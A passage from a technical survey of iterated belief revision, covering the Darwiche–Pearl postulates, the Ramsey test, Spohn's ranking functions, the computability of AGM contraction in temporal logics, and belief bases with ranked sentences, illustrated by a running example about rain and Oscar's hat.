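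Independence does not apply to the example of Oscar's hat, because the agent would have believed r if it had learned h alone. The starting ranking also has no ties, so restrained revision gives the same result as natural revision, and the agent again believes that it rains.

Booth and Meyer also correct Darwiche and Pearl's restatement of extensionality, which requires equivalent inputs to produce the same beliefs but not the same ranking. Under that version, an agent could hold the same beliefs after learning r as after learning ¬¬r, but then form different opinions about the hat on learning ¬r. The corrected postulate requires the rankings to be the same.

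DP2 is the most disputed of the four. In an example by Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez, someone who knows nothing about an electric circuit learns that its adder and its multiplier both work, and later that the multiplier does not. They should surely still believe that the adder works. But "the multiplier does not work" contradicts the conjunction they learned first, so DP2 requires them to give up the whole conjunction, including the belief that the adder works.

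Jin and Thielscher reply that DP2 treats an input as a single item of information. If the person had learned the two facts one after the other, Independence and DP2 together would preserve the belief about the adder. Chandler and Booth (2025), in *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation*, support a related defence by James Delgrande and Yi Jin, in which the person learns a set of two sentences rather than their conjunction. The belief set is the same at first, but the rankings may differ, so a later revision can produce different beliefs in the two cases. Chandler and Booth's general method for such inputs combines several rankings into one. The defence is convincing for the circuit, but it means that the sentence an agent accepts does not fully describe what it has learned.

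Rohit Parikh proposed a principle of relevance, under which new information about one subject should not change beliefs about unrelated subjects. This principle is compatible with the AGM postulates, but *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* (Aravanis and colleagues, 2019) shows that it conflicts with the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. Anyone who wants both has to weaken one of them.

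### Which rankings an agent can reach

Recent work has produced more comparisons and extensions than agreement. In *Iterated belief revision*, Liberatore (2025) compares ten methods and asks which rankings an agent can reach through some sequence of inputs, instead of which postulates each single step satisfies.

An agent that uses natural, lexicographic or restrained revision can reach any ranking from a starting point of no opinions, and it can also completely reverse a ranking. For example, to turn w1, w4, w2, w3 into w3, w2, w4, w1, it learns complete descriptions of w1, w4, w2 and w3 in that order, and each world moves to the top when the agent learns its description.

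Once an agent has ranked one world above another, none of the three methods can make it rank them equally, because the methods split groups of equally plausible worlds but never merge them. For example, if an agent thinks it more plausible that Oscar will forget his hat in the rain than that he will wear it on a dry day, no news could lead it to regard the two as equally plausible.

Other methods can merge groups, but none of the ten can turn every ranking into every other. One obstacle is that, under any method where revising by p always produces belief in p and learning a logical truth changes nothing, an agent can never return to complete ignorance, in which all worlds are on one level. If learning p produced that ranking, p would have to be true in all worlds, so p would be a logical truth and the agent would already have had that ranking.

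Liberatore concludes that no method has emerged as best for every use. *On Definite Iterated Belief Revision with Belief Algebras* (2025) instead strengthens the rules until only one revision operator satisfies them, so the case for that operator depends on the case for the added rules. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) extends the Darwiche–Pearl postulates and Independence to several agents, and finds that full meet revision violates DP2 there, as it does for a single agent.

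### Revising the whole epistemic state

Michael Freund and Daniel Lehmann pointed out in 1994 that DP2 conflicts with the AGM postulates if revision depends only on the belief set. Suppose one agent has no opinions and another believes only r ∨ h. Both learn r, which is compatible with their beliefs, so both now have the belief set Cn({r}). Then both learn ¬r. DP2 requires each agent to end up with the beliefs it would have had after learning only ¬r, so the second believes h and the first does not. But if revision depends only on the belief set, both must end up with the same beliefs.

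By DP2, each agent must believe what it would have believed if it had learned only ¬r. The first agent must therefore believe Cn({¬r}). The second must also believe h, which follows from ¬r and r ∨ h. A revision function that depends only on the belief set and the input would have to give two different results for revising Cn({r}) by ¬r.

Freund and Lehmann responded by rejecting DP2 and proposing that an agent that learns something contrary to its beliefs should start from scratch, regardless of what it believed. Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern argue instead, in *Belief Revision: A Critique*, first presented in 1996, that the notation K * p suggests that only the belief set and the input matter. Yet the AGM postulates describe an agent that behaves as if it had a ranking, and a belief set in an ordinary propositional language cannot express one.

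Even if the ranking is implicit in the function *, the agent may not use the same function next time, because learning something can change how firmly it holds its beliefs. Friedman and Halpern conclude that revision should take an epistemic state E and a sentence, and return a new epistemic state. The postulates must then be restated in terms of Bel(E), the belief set of E. Success, for example, becomes p ∈ Bel(E * p). The two agents above are no longer a problem, because they have the same belief set but different epistemic states.

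Vacuity and inclusion imply that an agent that already believes p keeps the same belief set on learning p. Under the restatement, however, its epistemic state may still change. Suppose the ranked agent, which believes r, hears again that it rains. Lexicographic revision changes its ranking to w1, w2, w4, w3. If it then learns ¬(r ∧ h), it moves to w2 and still believes that it rains. Without the repeated news, it would have moved to w4.

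Friedman and Halpern's broader complaint is that researchers propose postulates without saying what situation they have in mind, and above all what status the input has. They describe two possibilities:

- The agent treats its observations as knowledge. It can then never observe r and later ¬r, so DP2 has nothing to apply to. An agent that observes ¬r and then h must end up in w3, because both observations are true.
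- The agent's observations compete with its existing beliefs. A scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster may not give this up after a single experiment, so even success can fail.

This is why the example of Oscar's hat has no answer as stated. Looking out of the window fits the first situation, and hearing a passer-by's remark fits the second.

Darwiche and Pearl also adopted epistemic states but did not define them. According to *An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update* (2023), they required only that each state have a belief set. The state is usually taken to be a ranking of worlds, though Aravanis and colleagues prove that the Darwiche–Pearl postulates permit some revision policies that rankings cannot represent. Lehmann instead takes the state to be the list of everything the agent has learned. But the agent needs a fixed ranking from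 outside to work out its beliefs from the list, and Rott objects that it would then follow the same policy whatever it came to believe.

### Why the belief set cannot hold the conditionals

Every ranking corresponds to a set of conditional beliefs of the form "if I learned p, I would believe q". If the language had a sentence p ⇒ q for each of these beliefs, the belief set could contain the missing information. It would then determine how to revise, and each revised belief set would determine how to make the next revision.

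The Ramsey test, based on a suggestion by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, states when an agent should accept such a sentence:

(p ⇒ q) ∈ K if and only if q ∈ K * p.

Gärdenfors proved in 1986 that this test is incompatible with a set of plausible revision postulates. The example of the agent with the hat shows why. Suppose the agent starts with no opinion about the rain, the hat or any connection between them. Let A be its belief set if it learns r, B its belief set if it learns h, and C its belief set if it learns both.

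1. An agent with belief set A can consistently add ¬(r ∧ h). By vacuity, it would keep r. So A contains the conditional ¬(r ∧ h) ⇒ r.
2. For the same reason, B contains ¬(r ∧ h) ⇒ h.
3. The agent can reach C by adding h to A or by adding r to B. By vacuity it loses nothing either way, so C contains both conditionals.
4. By the Ramsey test, an agent with belief set C that learns ¬(r ∧ h) must believe both r and h. By success, it also believes ¬(r ∧ h), so its beliefs are inconsistent although the input is not. This violates the consistency postulate.

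The third step seems the weakest. An agent that believes only r would keep it on learning ¬(r ∧ h), but if it also believed h, it would have a reason to doubt r. Learning h should therefore remove the conditional "if ¬(r ∧ h), then r", even though h contradicts none of the agent's beliefs about the world. Contraction can add a conditional, which violates inclusion. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hotel guest who stops believing that the man next door is deaf comes to believe that playing the trumpet at night would keep him awake.

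Rott responded by rejecting the Ramsey test as a criterion for conditionals. Levi kept the test but denied that conditionals that pass it belong in the belief set. According to the encyclopedia, no AGM-style operation is generally accepted as an adequate treatment of conditionals. Jin and Thielscher take the theorem as the reason to distinguish belief sets from epistemic states, which means storing the ranking separately and giving it its own update rule.

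### Spohn's rule for changing ranks

Spohn's ranking functions provide the fullest such rule. Let κ(w) be the rank of a world, and κ(p) the lowest rank of any world where p is true. The agent learns p together with a number n, the firmness with which it is to believe p afterwards. The new ranks are:

- κ(w) − κ(p), if p is true in w;
- κ(w) − κ(¬p) + n, if p is false in w.

The rule shifts the worlds where p is true down together until the lowest-ranked has rank 0, and shifts the worlds where p is false together until the lowest-ranked has rank n. Within each group, the differences between ranks stay the same.

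In the ranked example, w1, w4, w2 and w3 have ranks 0, 1, 2 and 3. Learning ¬r gives w4 rank 0 and w3 rank 2 whatever the firmness, while the ranks of w1 and w2 depend on n:

| Firmness of ¬r | w4 | w3 | w1 | w2 | Belief about the weather after then learning h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | It rains |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | No opinion |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | It does not rain |

A passer-by's remark might have firmness 1, and a look out of the window firmness 3 or more. If the agent treats the observation as knowledge, its firmness is infinite. The result agrees with natural revision at firmness 1 and with lexicographic revision at firmness 3, so it depends on the firmness as well as the sentence.

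Spohn's rule can also undo a change exactly. From any row of the table, learning r with firmness 1, its original firmness, returns all four worlds to their original ranks. Lexicographic revision does not allow this. After learning ¬r and then r, the agent has the ranking w1, w2, w4, w3, with w2 and w4 swapped from their original order.

The drawback is that the agent needs more information about both its prior beliefs and each input. Distances between ranks matter, so if w3 had started at rank 10, the agent would have needed to believe ¬r with a firmness of more than 9 to keep that belief after seeing the hat. Each input also needs a number giving its firmness. Darwiche and Pearl's early operator avoids the need for this number by giving any newly accepted sentence a firmness of 1, which Friedman and Halpern call ad hoc.

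In Spohn's rule, n is the final firmness of the belief, not the strength of the evidence, so hearing the same remark three times with n = 1 leaves ¬r at firmness 1. Jin and Thielscher change the rule so that evidence accumulates. Their reinforcement revision treats the worlds with p as Spohn does, but adds the strength of the evidence to the old rank of every world without p. In the example, an agent that hears one remark of strength 1 concludes from the hat that it is raining. After two such remarks it has no opinion, and after three it believes the weather is dry.

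This version still needs a number for how firmly the agent should hold each piece of evidence, and Friedman and Halpern see no well-motivated general way to choose it. In later work with Boutilier, they proposed starting from how plausible it is that the agent would make each observation in each possible world. For example, a passer-by might easily say that the rain has stopped when it has not, but the agent would rarely see a dry street in the rain. How firmly the agent should hold an observation then follows from its beliefs about the sources of its observations, so its epistemic state has to include those beliefs as well.

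## Which revisions can be computed

Suppose an agent has an entrenchment ordering and wants to revise its beliefs only once, so it does not need an ordering for the next belief set. An algorithm for this revision still faces three difficulties. The belief set is infinite, so the algorithm cannot write it out. The ordering compares infinitely many sentences, so the algorithm needs a finite description of it. The postulates also refer to which sentences follow from which others, and in some logics no algorithm can determine this.

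### Finitely many simple sentences

Every AGM revision and contraction is still computable when the language has finitely many simple sentences, as with rain and Oscar's hat. An algorithm can store the rank of every possible world in a table. To revise by p, it keeps the lowest-ranked worlds where p is true. The agent then believes q if q is true in all of these worlds, and a single sentence describing them implies the whole new belief set.

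The table may be too large to use. Nebel (1996) points out in *How Hard is it to Revise a Belief Base?* that the ordering usually requires an amount of information that is exponential, or even doubly exponential, in the size of a list of sentences that implies the agent's beliefs. A shorter description would not make revision easy, because every method of revision has to solve the satisfiability problem, which asks whether a sentence is true in any possible world. K * p contains the contradiction r ∧ ¬r exactly when p is true in no world, so a quick way to check revised beliefs for contradictions would also solve satisfiability quickly. No known algorithm for satisfiability is fast in every case.

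*On Computational Aspects of Iterated Belief Change* (Schwind, Konieczny and colleagues, 2020) measures how much harder revision is than satisfiability. It represents a ranking of worlds as a list of sentences, exactly one of which is true in each world. The ranked example becomes the list r ∧ h, ¬r ∧ ¬h, r ∧ ¬h, ¬r ∧ h. The list can be short even when there are many worlds. An agent that believes only r and considers all dry worlds equally plausible needs just r and ¬r, however many simple sentences its language has.

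To revise by p, the algorithm finds the first sentence on the list that is compatible with p and adds p to it. It can find that sentence by binary search, first testing whether p is compatible with any sentence in the first half of the list. For a list of a thousand sentences, the search takes ten satisfiability tests, and one more shows whether the agent now believes q. Schwind and colleagues prove that no revision satisfying the AGM postulates is easier in the worst case. For every such revision, deciding whether the agent believes q is complete for Θp2, the class of problems that a fast algorithm can solve using a number of satisfiability tests that grows with the logarithm of the input's size.

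Each revision can at most double the number of sentences on the list, but an agent that starts with no opinions and learns twenty unrelated simple sentences by lexicographic revision ends up with more than a million. It could store the sequence of inputs instead. Liberatore had shown that for many methods, deciding what the agent believes is then in a somewhat harder class, where the number of satisfiability tests can grow polynomially with the input's size. In practice, programs often solve large satisfiability problems quickly, and Schwind and colleagues used such programs to carry out seven methods of belief change on large inputs in reasonable time.

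Hypothetical questions, such as whether Oscar would wear his hat if it were dry and he then caught a cold, can take more computation to answer, though algorithms exist for all the kinds described here. Eiter and Gottlob studied revision in propositional logic in *On the Complexity of Propositional Knowledge Base Revision, Updates, and Counterfactuals* (1992). In *The Complexity of Nested Counterfactuals and Iterated Knowledge Base Revisions* (1993), they proved that questions about a sequence of revisions are complete for Πp2, a class of problems that ask whether every object of one kind has a matching object of another. If the question may also contain negations between the steps, it is as hard as any problem that an algorithm can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, but possibly exponential time.

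### When no algorithm decides what follows

In first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", the same argument shows that no algorithm can compute a revision that satisfies the AGM postulates, whatever the ordering. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every first-order sentence whether it is consistent. K * p contains a contradiction exactly when p is inconsistent, so an algorithm that could always determine whether K * p contains q would also decide whether p is consistent.

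An algorithm may still be able to produce premises for the new belief set. For an agent with no opinions, K * p is Cn({p}), so the algorithm only has to print p. But no algorithm can determine in general whether the agent now believes some other sentence.

### Finite descriptions of infinite belief sets

Hansson (2007), in *Three Approaches to Finitude in Belief Change*, argues that since neither a human mind nor a computer can directly handle infinite objects, a realistic theory should use only belief states that have a finite representation. An agent in such a state may still have infinitely many beliefs. Hansson believes that the Catholic Church has exactly one pope, and so believes for every positive integer n that it has at least one and at most n. No two of these beliefs are equivalent, but the one for n = 1 implies all the others. Gärdenfors and Makinson had written that belief sets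 in applications would always contain only finitely many non-equivalent beliefs, which Hansson considers unnecessarily harsh.

He instead requires K to have a finite base, a finite set of sentences that implies everything in K, and K ÷ p to have one for every p. He also requires that contracting K lead to only finitely many different belief sets, because a finite agent's beliefs cannot support infinitely many distinctions.

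AGM contraction cannot meet this last demand in the example of the popes. The agent believes that the Church does not have exactly two popes, that it does not have exactly three, and so on. By recovery, an agent that gives up "not exactly two" keeps "if not exactly two, then not exactly three". Since "not exactly three" also holds if there are exactly two, the agent must keep it. By the same argument, giving up any one belief in the series leaves all the others in place, so the contractions have infinitely many different results.

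AGM contraction can also turn a belief set with a finite base into one that has none. Suppose the language has infinitely many simple sentences and the agent believes only r and its consequences. Among the worlds where r is false, the agent considers one, w, more plausible than the rest, which it ranks equally. Contraction based on this ranking satisfies all eight postulates. When the agent gives up r, its new beliefs are the sentences true in w and in every world where r is true. If these beliefs had a finite base, the conjunction b of its sentences would be true in exactly those worlds, so b ∧ ¬r would be true only in w. But b ∧ ¬r contains only finitely many simple sentences, so it is also true in any world that differs from w only in simple sentences it doesn't contain. The new beliefs therefore have no finite base.

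Hansson's solution, *specified meet contraction*, relies on the fact that full meet contraction always preserves finite bases. If a sentence k implies all of K, then p → k implies everything that remains after full meet contraction by p. To give up p, the agent performs full meet contraction by another sentence f(p), where f is a fixed function. For example, the agent that connects the hat with the rain gives up r through full meet contraction by r ∨ h, which leaves Cn({(r ∨ h) → (r ∧ h)}), or Cn({r ↔ h}), as before. According to a review of *Specified meet contraction* (2008), suitable conditions on f yield exactly those AGM contractions that preserve finite bases. If K has no finite base, no contraction can remove just finitely many sentences from it, but *Finite Contractions on Infinite Belief Sets* (2012) shows how to confine the change to a finitely based part of K.

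A belief set without a finite base may still have another kind of finite description. For example, w could be the world where every simple sentence is false. This English description identifies w, although no sentence of the agent's language does. Klumpp and Ribeiro (2024), in *Effective AGM Belief Contraction*, therefore consider every possible method of description. They define an encoding as a finite alphabet and a rule that assigns belief sets to some of the finite strings over that alphabet.

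Their main example is linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes an endless sequence of moments and has expressions for "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". Engineers use it to specify how hardware and software should behave. A belief set in LTL could be described by a finite base or by finite models, which are diagrams of states and the possible steps between them. Each method covers belief sets that the other does not:

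- "It will rain eventually" is a single sentence, but no finite set of models captures it. A model with m states must reach rain within m days, since otherwise it could circle through dry states for ever. So any finite set of models supports some belief of the form "it will rain within m days", which does not follow from "it will rain eventually".
- "It rains every other day", with the days in between left open, fits in one small model, but no LTL sentence expresses it.

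Klumpp and Ribeiro prove that no encoding covers every belief set in the logics they study. These logics have infinitely many possible worlds, and different sets of worlds always give different belief sets. An infinite collection has uncountably many subsets, too many for even an infinite list. The finite strings of an alphabet can all be listed in order of length, so there are too few of them to encode every belief set.

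### Orderings that no program can follow

Even if the agent is restricted to belief sets that have a code, its ordering may contain information that no algorithm can extract. Suppose the language has r, h and, for each number n, a simple sentence meaning "it is dry in n days". The agent believes only r. It ranks the worlds where today is dry by how soon the next dry day comes, with sooner being more plausible and worlds with no later dry day ranked last. Among worlds whose next dry day is n days away, it prefers those where Oscar wears his hat if n is in a certain set S of numbers, and those where he is bareheaded if n is not.

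This agent satisfies all eight postulates, and its belief sets always have finite bases. If it learns that today is dry and that the next dry day is in n days, it concludes that Oscar wears his hat exactly when n is in S. If S is the set of even numbers, a short program can compute the agent's revisions. But suppose we number all computer programs and let S contain the numbers of those that eventually stop. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide which programs stop, so no algorithm can compute the agent's revisions.

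Klumpp and Ribeiro show that such cases are unavoidable in the logics they study. They consider a collection of belief sets that all have codes, and require each to have at least one AGM contraction whose results stay in the collection. They also assume an algorithm that decides logical equivalence, so the problem with first-order logic does not arise. They prove that a belief set K in the collection has uncomputable contractions that satisfy all eight postulates and stay in the collection if and only if K contains infinitely many non-equivalent sentences.

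The proof uses what Klumpp and Ribeiro call a cleaving, an infinite set of non-equivalent sentences in which the disjunction of any two is a logical truth. The sentences about the popes are an example. Another, adapted from theirs, contains for each n the LTL sentence "if it rains in n days, it rains on at least two days". The sentences for days 3 and 5 cannot both be false, because it would then rain on both days but on at most one day in all.

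1. K contains a cleaving. If K ruled out only n worlds, it would have at most 2ⁿ non-equivalent members, so it must rule out infinitely many. In these logics a single sentence can describe a whole world. K therefore contains a dual atom for each world it rules out, and no two dual atoms are false in the same world.
2. Every way of arranging the cleaving in a sequence yields a new contraction. Start with a contraction that satisfies all eight postulates and stays within the stock. To give up a belief p, the agent finds the first sentence c in the sequence for which p ∨ c is not a logical truth, and gives up p ∨ c by the original contraction. If there is no such c, it gives up p as before. Since p implies p ∨ c, the agent loses p either way. Every new result is also a result of the original contraction, so it stays within the stock, and Klumpp and Ribeiro check that all eight postulates still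 hold.
3. Different sequences yield different contractions. Suppose c comes before d in one sequence and after it in another, and the agent gives up c ∧ d. With the first sequence it gives up c and keeps d, and with the second it gives up d and keeps c.
4. An infinite set can be arranged in uncountably many sequences, so there are uncountably many such contractions. Programs are finite texts, so they fit on one list, and each computes at most one contraction. All but countably many of the contractions therefore have no program.

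The last step requires a single encoding for all the contractions. Klumpp and Ribeiro call a contraction computable if a program computes it under some encoding of the stock. Taken literally, this definition is too broad. For any contraction, one could choose an encoding in which the text of p is itself a code for K ÷ p, and a program that copies its input would then compute the contraction. The theorem holds if the encoding is fixed in advance, as it would be for any actual agent.

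The proof also sometimes produces contractions that nobody would want. If the agent uses all the dual atoms from step 1, p ∨ c is false in just one world, so the new contraction opens one world at a time. This is maxichoice contraction, which left the owner of the stopped watch with an opinion on life after death. But other cleavings avoid this. In a language with both r and h, each sentence about rain on at least two days is false in many worlds, which differ in when Oscar wears his hat. If the original contraction opens all these worlds, so does the new one.

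### Which logics the theorems cover

The theorems apply to logics that have "not" and "or" with their usual meanings, infinitely many non-equivalent sentences, and a single sentence for each possible world that describes it completely. Klumpp and Ribeiro call these logics compendious, and prove that five well-known ones qualify:

| Logic | What it can describe | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic, finitely many simple sentences | Finitely many worlds | No, every contraction is computable |
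| Propositional logic, infinitely many simple sentences | Worlds that no single sentence describes completely | No |
| First-order logic | Objects and their properties, with "all" and "some" | No |
| LTL | One endless sequence of moments | Yes |
| CTL and CTL* | Futures that branch | Yes |
| μ-calculus | Branching futures, with conditions that refer back to themselves | Yes |
| Monadic second-order logic | Moments and sets of moments | Yes |

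No logic in the "yes" rows is compact, although compactness was one of Gärdenfors's original assumptions. In LTL, for example, "it will rain eventually" is inconsistent with the infinite set "it does not rain today", "it does not rain tomorrow" and so on, but consistent with every finite subset of it. Compactness fails in every compendious logic because there are infinitely many worlds, each with its own complete description. The negations of all these descriptions cannot be true together, although any finite number of them can. Klumpp and Ribeiro therefore rely on a version of AGM contraction that Ribeiro, Abhaya Nayak and Renata Wassermann developed in 2018 for logics without compactness. In this version, the agent chooses worlds directly and keeps the old beliefs that are true in all of them.

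The theorems thus leave out the infinite languages for which the AGM theory was first developed. Both conclusions still hold in propositional logic with infinitely many simple sentences, for simpler reasons. Every set of simple sentences generates a different belief set, so there are too many belief sets to encode. The example of the agent that ranks worlds by the next dry day shows that some revisions are uncomputable.

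### Computable contractions in temporal logic

Some contractions are computable and others are not, just as addition has a program even though most functions from numbers to numbers have none. The postulates do not guarantee that changes of belief are computable, so anyone who wants a program has to choose an ordering that a program can use. Klumpp and Ribeiro do this for LTL with Büchi automata.

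A Büchi automaton is a finite diagram of states that reads an infinite sequence, here a record of which days are rainy. It accepts the sequence if it can pass through marked states infinitely often while reading it. The automaton represents the belief set of all LTL sentences true in every sequence it accepts. Büchi automata can represent all belief sets that have a finite base or a finite set of models, and some that have neither.

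To give up a belief p, the agent needs a second automaton that accepts only sequences where p is false. The union of the two automata, which accepts whatever either accepts, represents the new belief set. Klumpp and Ribeiro prove that every contraction that satisfies the six basic postulates and stays within this encoding works this way. They also prove that such a contraction is computable exactly when some algorithm finds a suitable second automaton for each p.

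The agent's preferences can yield a computable contraction. A third finite automaton can compare any two of infinitely many worlds. It reads their sequences side by side and accepts the pair if the second world is more plausible than the first. From this automaton and p, an algorithm can construct another that accepts the most plausible worlds where p is false. The contraction satisfies all eight postulates if the preferences meet two conditions. For every sentence that is not a logical truth, there must be most plausible worlds among those where it is false. Any two worlds that the agent does not rank against each other must also compare in the same way with every other world.

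In an example adapted from Klumpp and Ribeiro, who use a man's swimming instead of rain, a sequence of days is more plausible the sooner it first rains. The agent believes that it will rain infinitely often, and that from some day on, whenever it rains, it rains again within two days. Suppose the agent gives up the first belief. The most plausible sequences where that belief is false are those where it rains today but only finitely often. The agent now considers these possible too. It keeps the second belief because that belief is also true in these sequences, since no rain falls after the last rainy day.

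Klumpp and Ribeiro say only that uncomputability is likely to affect revision as well. For Büchi automata, this follows from the Harper identity. If a program could compute K * ¬p, taking the union of its output with the automaton for K would give K ÷ p, so the revision corresponding to an uncomputable contraction is always uncomputable. Computable contractions yield computable revisions by the Levi identity, because adding a sentence to a belief set is also a simple operation on automata.

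The construction does not tie the preference automaton to the current belief set, so the agent can keep using it after each change. The agent's epistemic state then consists of two finite automata, and an algorithm computes the next state from the current one and the input. This finite calculus for LTL satisfies the AGM postulates at every step, but the agent's preferences never change. When the input contradicts its beliefs, the agent moves to the most plausible sequences where the input is true, whatever it believed before. For example, an agent may expect rain today and learn that it will be dry the day after tomorrow. If it then finds that today is dry, it concludes that it will rain tomorrow and no longer believes that the day after will be dry.

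## Finite substitutes: belief bases, ranked beliefs and recorded reasons

The calculus for temporal logic stores an agent's preferences as an automaton, which few people could write down. Researchers in artificial intelligence have mostly started from a short list of sentences that someone has entered into a program. Some store only the list, some also rank the sentences, and some also record the agent's reason for each belief.

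### Belief bases

A belief base is a set of sentences, usually finite, from which the agent's other beliefs follow. If the base is A, the agent's belief set is Cn(A). When the agent changes its mind, it edits the base and loses any derived belief that the base no longer implies.

Two bases can imply the same belief set and still change differently. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe's base consists of these two sentences. Bob's consists of the first sentence and "Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it". Each base implies everything in the other. Both then learn that the party will not support the subsidy. Abe replaces his first sentence with its negation and still believes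 that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy. Bob makes the same replacement and concludes that she will not vote for it.

The two agents with opinions about Oscar's hat differ in the same way. The one that saw him leave could have the base {r, h}, and the one that connects the hat with the rain could have {r, r ↔ h}. On learning ¬r, the first moves to w3 and the second to w4. Here the choice of two sentences for the base determines the result of revision, as an ordering did for belief sets.

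To give up p, an agent first finds the remainders of its base, which are the maximal subsets that do not imply p. If the base is {r, h} and the agent gives up r, the only remainder is {h}, so it keeps h. If there are several remainders, it can keep the sentences they share, or keep their disjunction and so believe whatever follows from every one of them. Nebel (1989) studied the second method in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Belief Revision* and defined revision by the Levi identity.

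In Nebel's example, an engineer's base contains "the device is working" and "if the device is working, the output voltage is 5 volts". If she gives up the first sentence, the second alone doesn't imply that the output voltage is 5 volts, so she loses that belief too. With a belief set she might have kept it, since a belief set treats derived beliefs the same as any others. Nebel concludes that a theory of belief change does not need a separate mechanism for discarding beliefs that have lost their support, because the right contraction discards them as a side-effect.

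### Which postulates base contraction satisfies

Nebel's method satisfies the basic contraction postulates except recovery. Suppose the base is {r, r → h} and the agent gives up h. The remainders, which are the maximal subsets of the base that don't imply h, are {r} and {r → h}. Their disjunction is a logical truth, so the agent is left with only logical truths. If it then adds h, it regains r → h, which follows from h, but it doesn't regain r, so recovery fails.

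Nebel repairs this by adding the sentence "either the whole base is true, or the sentence given up is false" to the result. In the example, this is equivalent to h → r, so adding h brings back r. With the extra sentence, contraction satisfies all six basic postulates and conjunctive overlap. Revision is unaffected, because an agent revising by p gives up ¬p before adding p. The extra sentence is then "either the whole base is true, or p is true", which already follows from p. Nebel still sees a practical use for recovery in databases, where users may want to undo a deletion.

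Others prefer to do without recovery. In a case from Levi, someone believes that a coin was tossed and that it landed heads, and wonders whether it would have landed heads if someone had tossed it. To find out, they remove "the coin was tossed" and put it back. Recovery would also bring back "it landed heads", so the answer would be yes only because they already believed it. Contracting a belief base removes "it landed heads" too, because it implies that the coin was tossed, but putting "the coin was tossed" back does not restore it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, success, inclusion, relevance and uniformity characterise partial meet contraction on bases. Relevance limits losses, but for bases it does not imply recovery. Uniformity requires that removing p and removing q have the same effect if exactly the same subsets of the base imply them.

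Ronald Fagin and his colleagues, and separately Matthew Ginsberg, had concluded that belief revision depends on how the beliefs are written down. If an agent uses its whole belief set as a base, their method becomes full meet contraction and discards almost everything. Nebel proved, however, that his repaired base contraction is a partial meet contraction on the belief set, which selects the remainders that preserve as much of the base as possible. The theory of belief sets can therefore describe changes to a base, as long as we specify which sentences are in the base. Replacing each of those sentences with a logically equivalent one does not change the result.

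How an agent divides its beliefs into sentences affects which beliefs it can keep. An agent with the base {r, h} can give up r and keep h, but one with the base {r ∧ h} loses h as well. Nebel regards choosing the right form for the premises as one of the main tasks before revision.

The method still violates conjunctive inclusion, and therefore subexpansion. In the example of the three composers, suppose the base contains "Verdi is Italian", "Bizet is French" and "Satie is French", and no other nationalities are possible. If the agent learns that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, it must drop one of the first two sentences, and it keeps the third either way. If it learns that all three are compatriots, it can keep the first sentence alone or the other two together, so it leaves open whether all three are Italian or all French. Stalnaker's agent plans exactly these revisions. Nebel found it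 hard to think of a case where this violation leads to clearly wrong results.

### Ranking the sentences in the base

Nebel obtained the eighth postulate by ranking the sentences in the base by what he later called epistemic relevance. To compare two subsets of the base, the agent looks at the sentences that are in one but not the other, and prefers the subset that contains the highest-ranked of these. If no two sentences have the same rank, there is always a single best remainder. The agent can find it by going through the base from the highest rank down, keeping each sentence unless it would imply p together with those already kept. Nebel proved that the resulting contraction, with the extra sentence for recovery, satisfies all eight postulates.

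Keeping a single remainder of a belief set left the owner of the stopped watch with an opinion on life after death. Bases avoid this problem, because if "it is four o'clock" is the only sentence in the base, giving it up leaves no opinions. The base also stays short, since the agent deletes sentences instead of joining them into disjunctions. David McAllester's Reasoning Utility Package, a program from 1982, already worked this way, and Nebel describes it as fully rational except that its inference is incomplete.

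Relevance orderings need not respect logical consequence, so they can place r ∧ h above or below r. An entrenchment ordering cannot place r ∧ h above r, so anyone who draws one up has to know which sentences imply which. The postulates still hold with a relevance ordering, because the agent takes account of logic when it tests what the kept sentences imply.

The ordering takes little space to write down but is inflexible. In Doyle's example, an agent gives up a thousand beliefs to keep one. Adding the conjunction of the thousand to the top of the base would preserve them, but the agent would then also discard the single belief when it conflicted with only one of the thousand. A base that contained every dual atom could reproduce any entrenchment ordering, including one based on counting mistakes, but it would be as long as the list it was meant to replace.

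Nebel's method does not handle repeated change, because it does not give the new sentence a place in the ordering after a revision. If the agent uses disjunctions instead of a ranking, a single long sentence may replace its whole base, and Doyle points out that the next contraction may then remove everything that remains.

### Ranked lists that update themselves

The computer scientist Mary-Anne Williams set out to solve both problems, finite description and repeated change. *Iterated Theory Base Change* (1995) presents her solution, the finite partial entrenchment ranking, as one that stays within the AGM theory. It is a finite list of sentences with numbers that meets three conditions:

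- The sentences ranked above a given sentence do not together imply it.
- Contradictions have rank 0.
- Only logical truths have the highest rank.

The list also fixes the rank of every sentence not on it. The agent goes down the list from the top until the sentences it has passed imply the sentence in question. The level where this happens is the sentence's rank. If the whole list does not imply the sentence, its rank is 0 and the agent does not believe it.

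The ranked agent needs only three entries: h → r at 3, r → h at 2 and r at 1. The first two together imply r ↔ h, which therefore has rank 2. They imply neither h nor r ∨ h, but adding r implies both, so both have rank 1. All sixteen sentences get the same ranks as from the dual atoms.

An agent with twenty unrelated beliefs can store twenty numbers instead of ranking 1,048,575 dual atoms. Other sentences then get default ranks from the list, and these can be too low. Suppose the list contains only r at 2 and h at 1. Then r ∨ h has rank 2, the same as r. By the contraction rule, an agent that gives up r keeps h only if r ∨ h ranks above r, so it loses h, although nothing on the list connects the two. To keep h, it would have to list r ∨ h at a rank above 2.

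Williams's first rule for updating the list is called adjustment. The input is a sentence p and a number i for how firmly the agent is to believe it. If the agent does not already believe p that firmly, the rule has three steps:

1. Lower to 0 every listed sentence that the contraction rule removes when the agent gives up ¬p.
2. Add p with rank i.
3. Raise any listed sentence q that ranks below both i and p → q to the lower of those two ranks.

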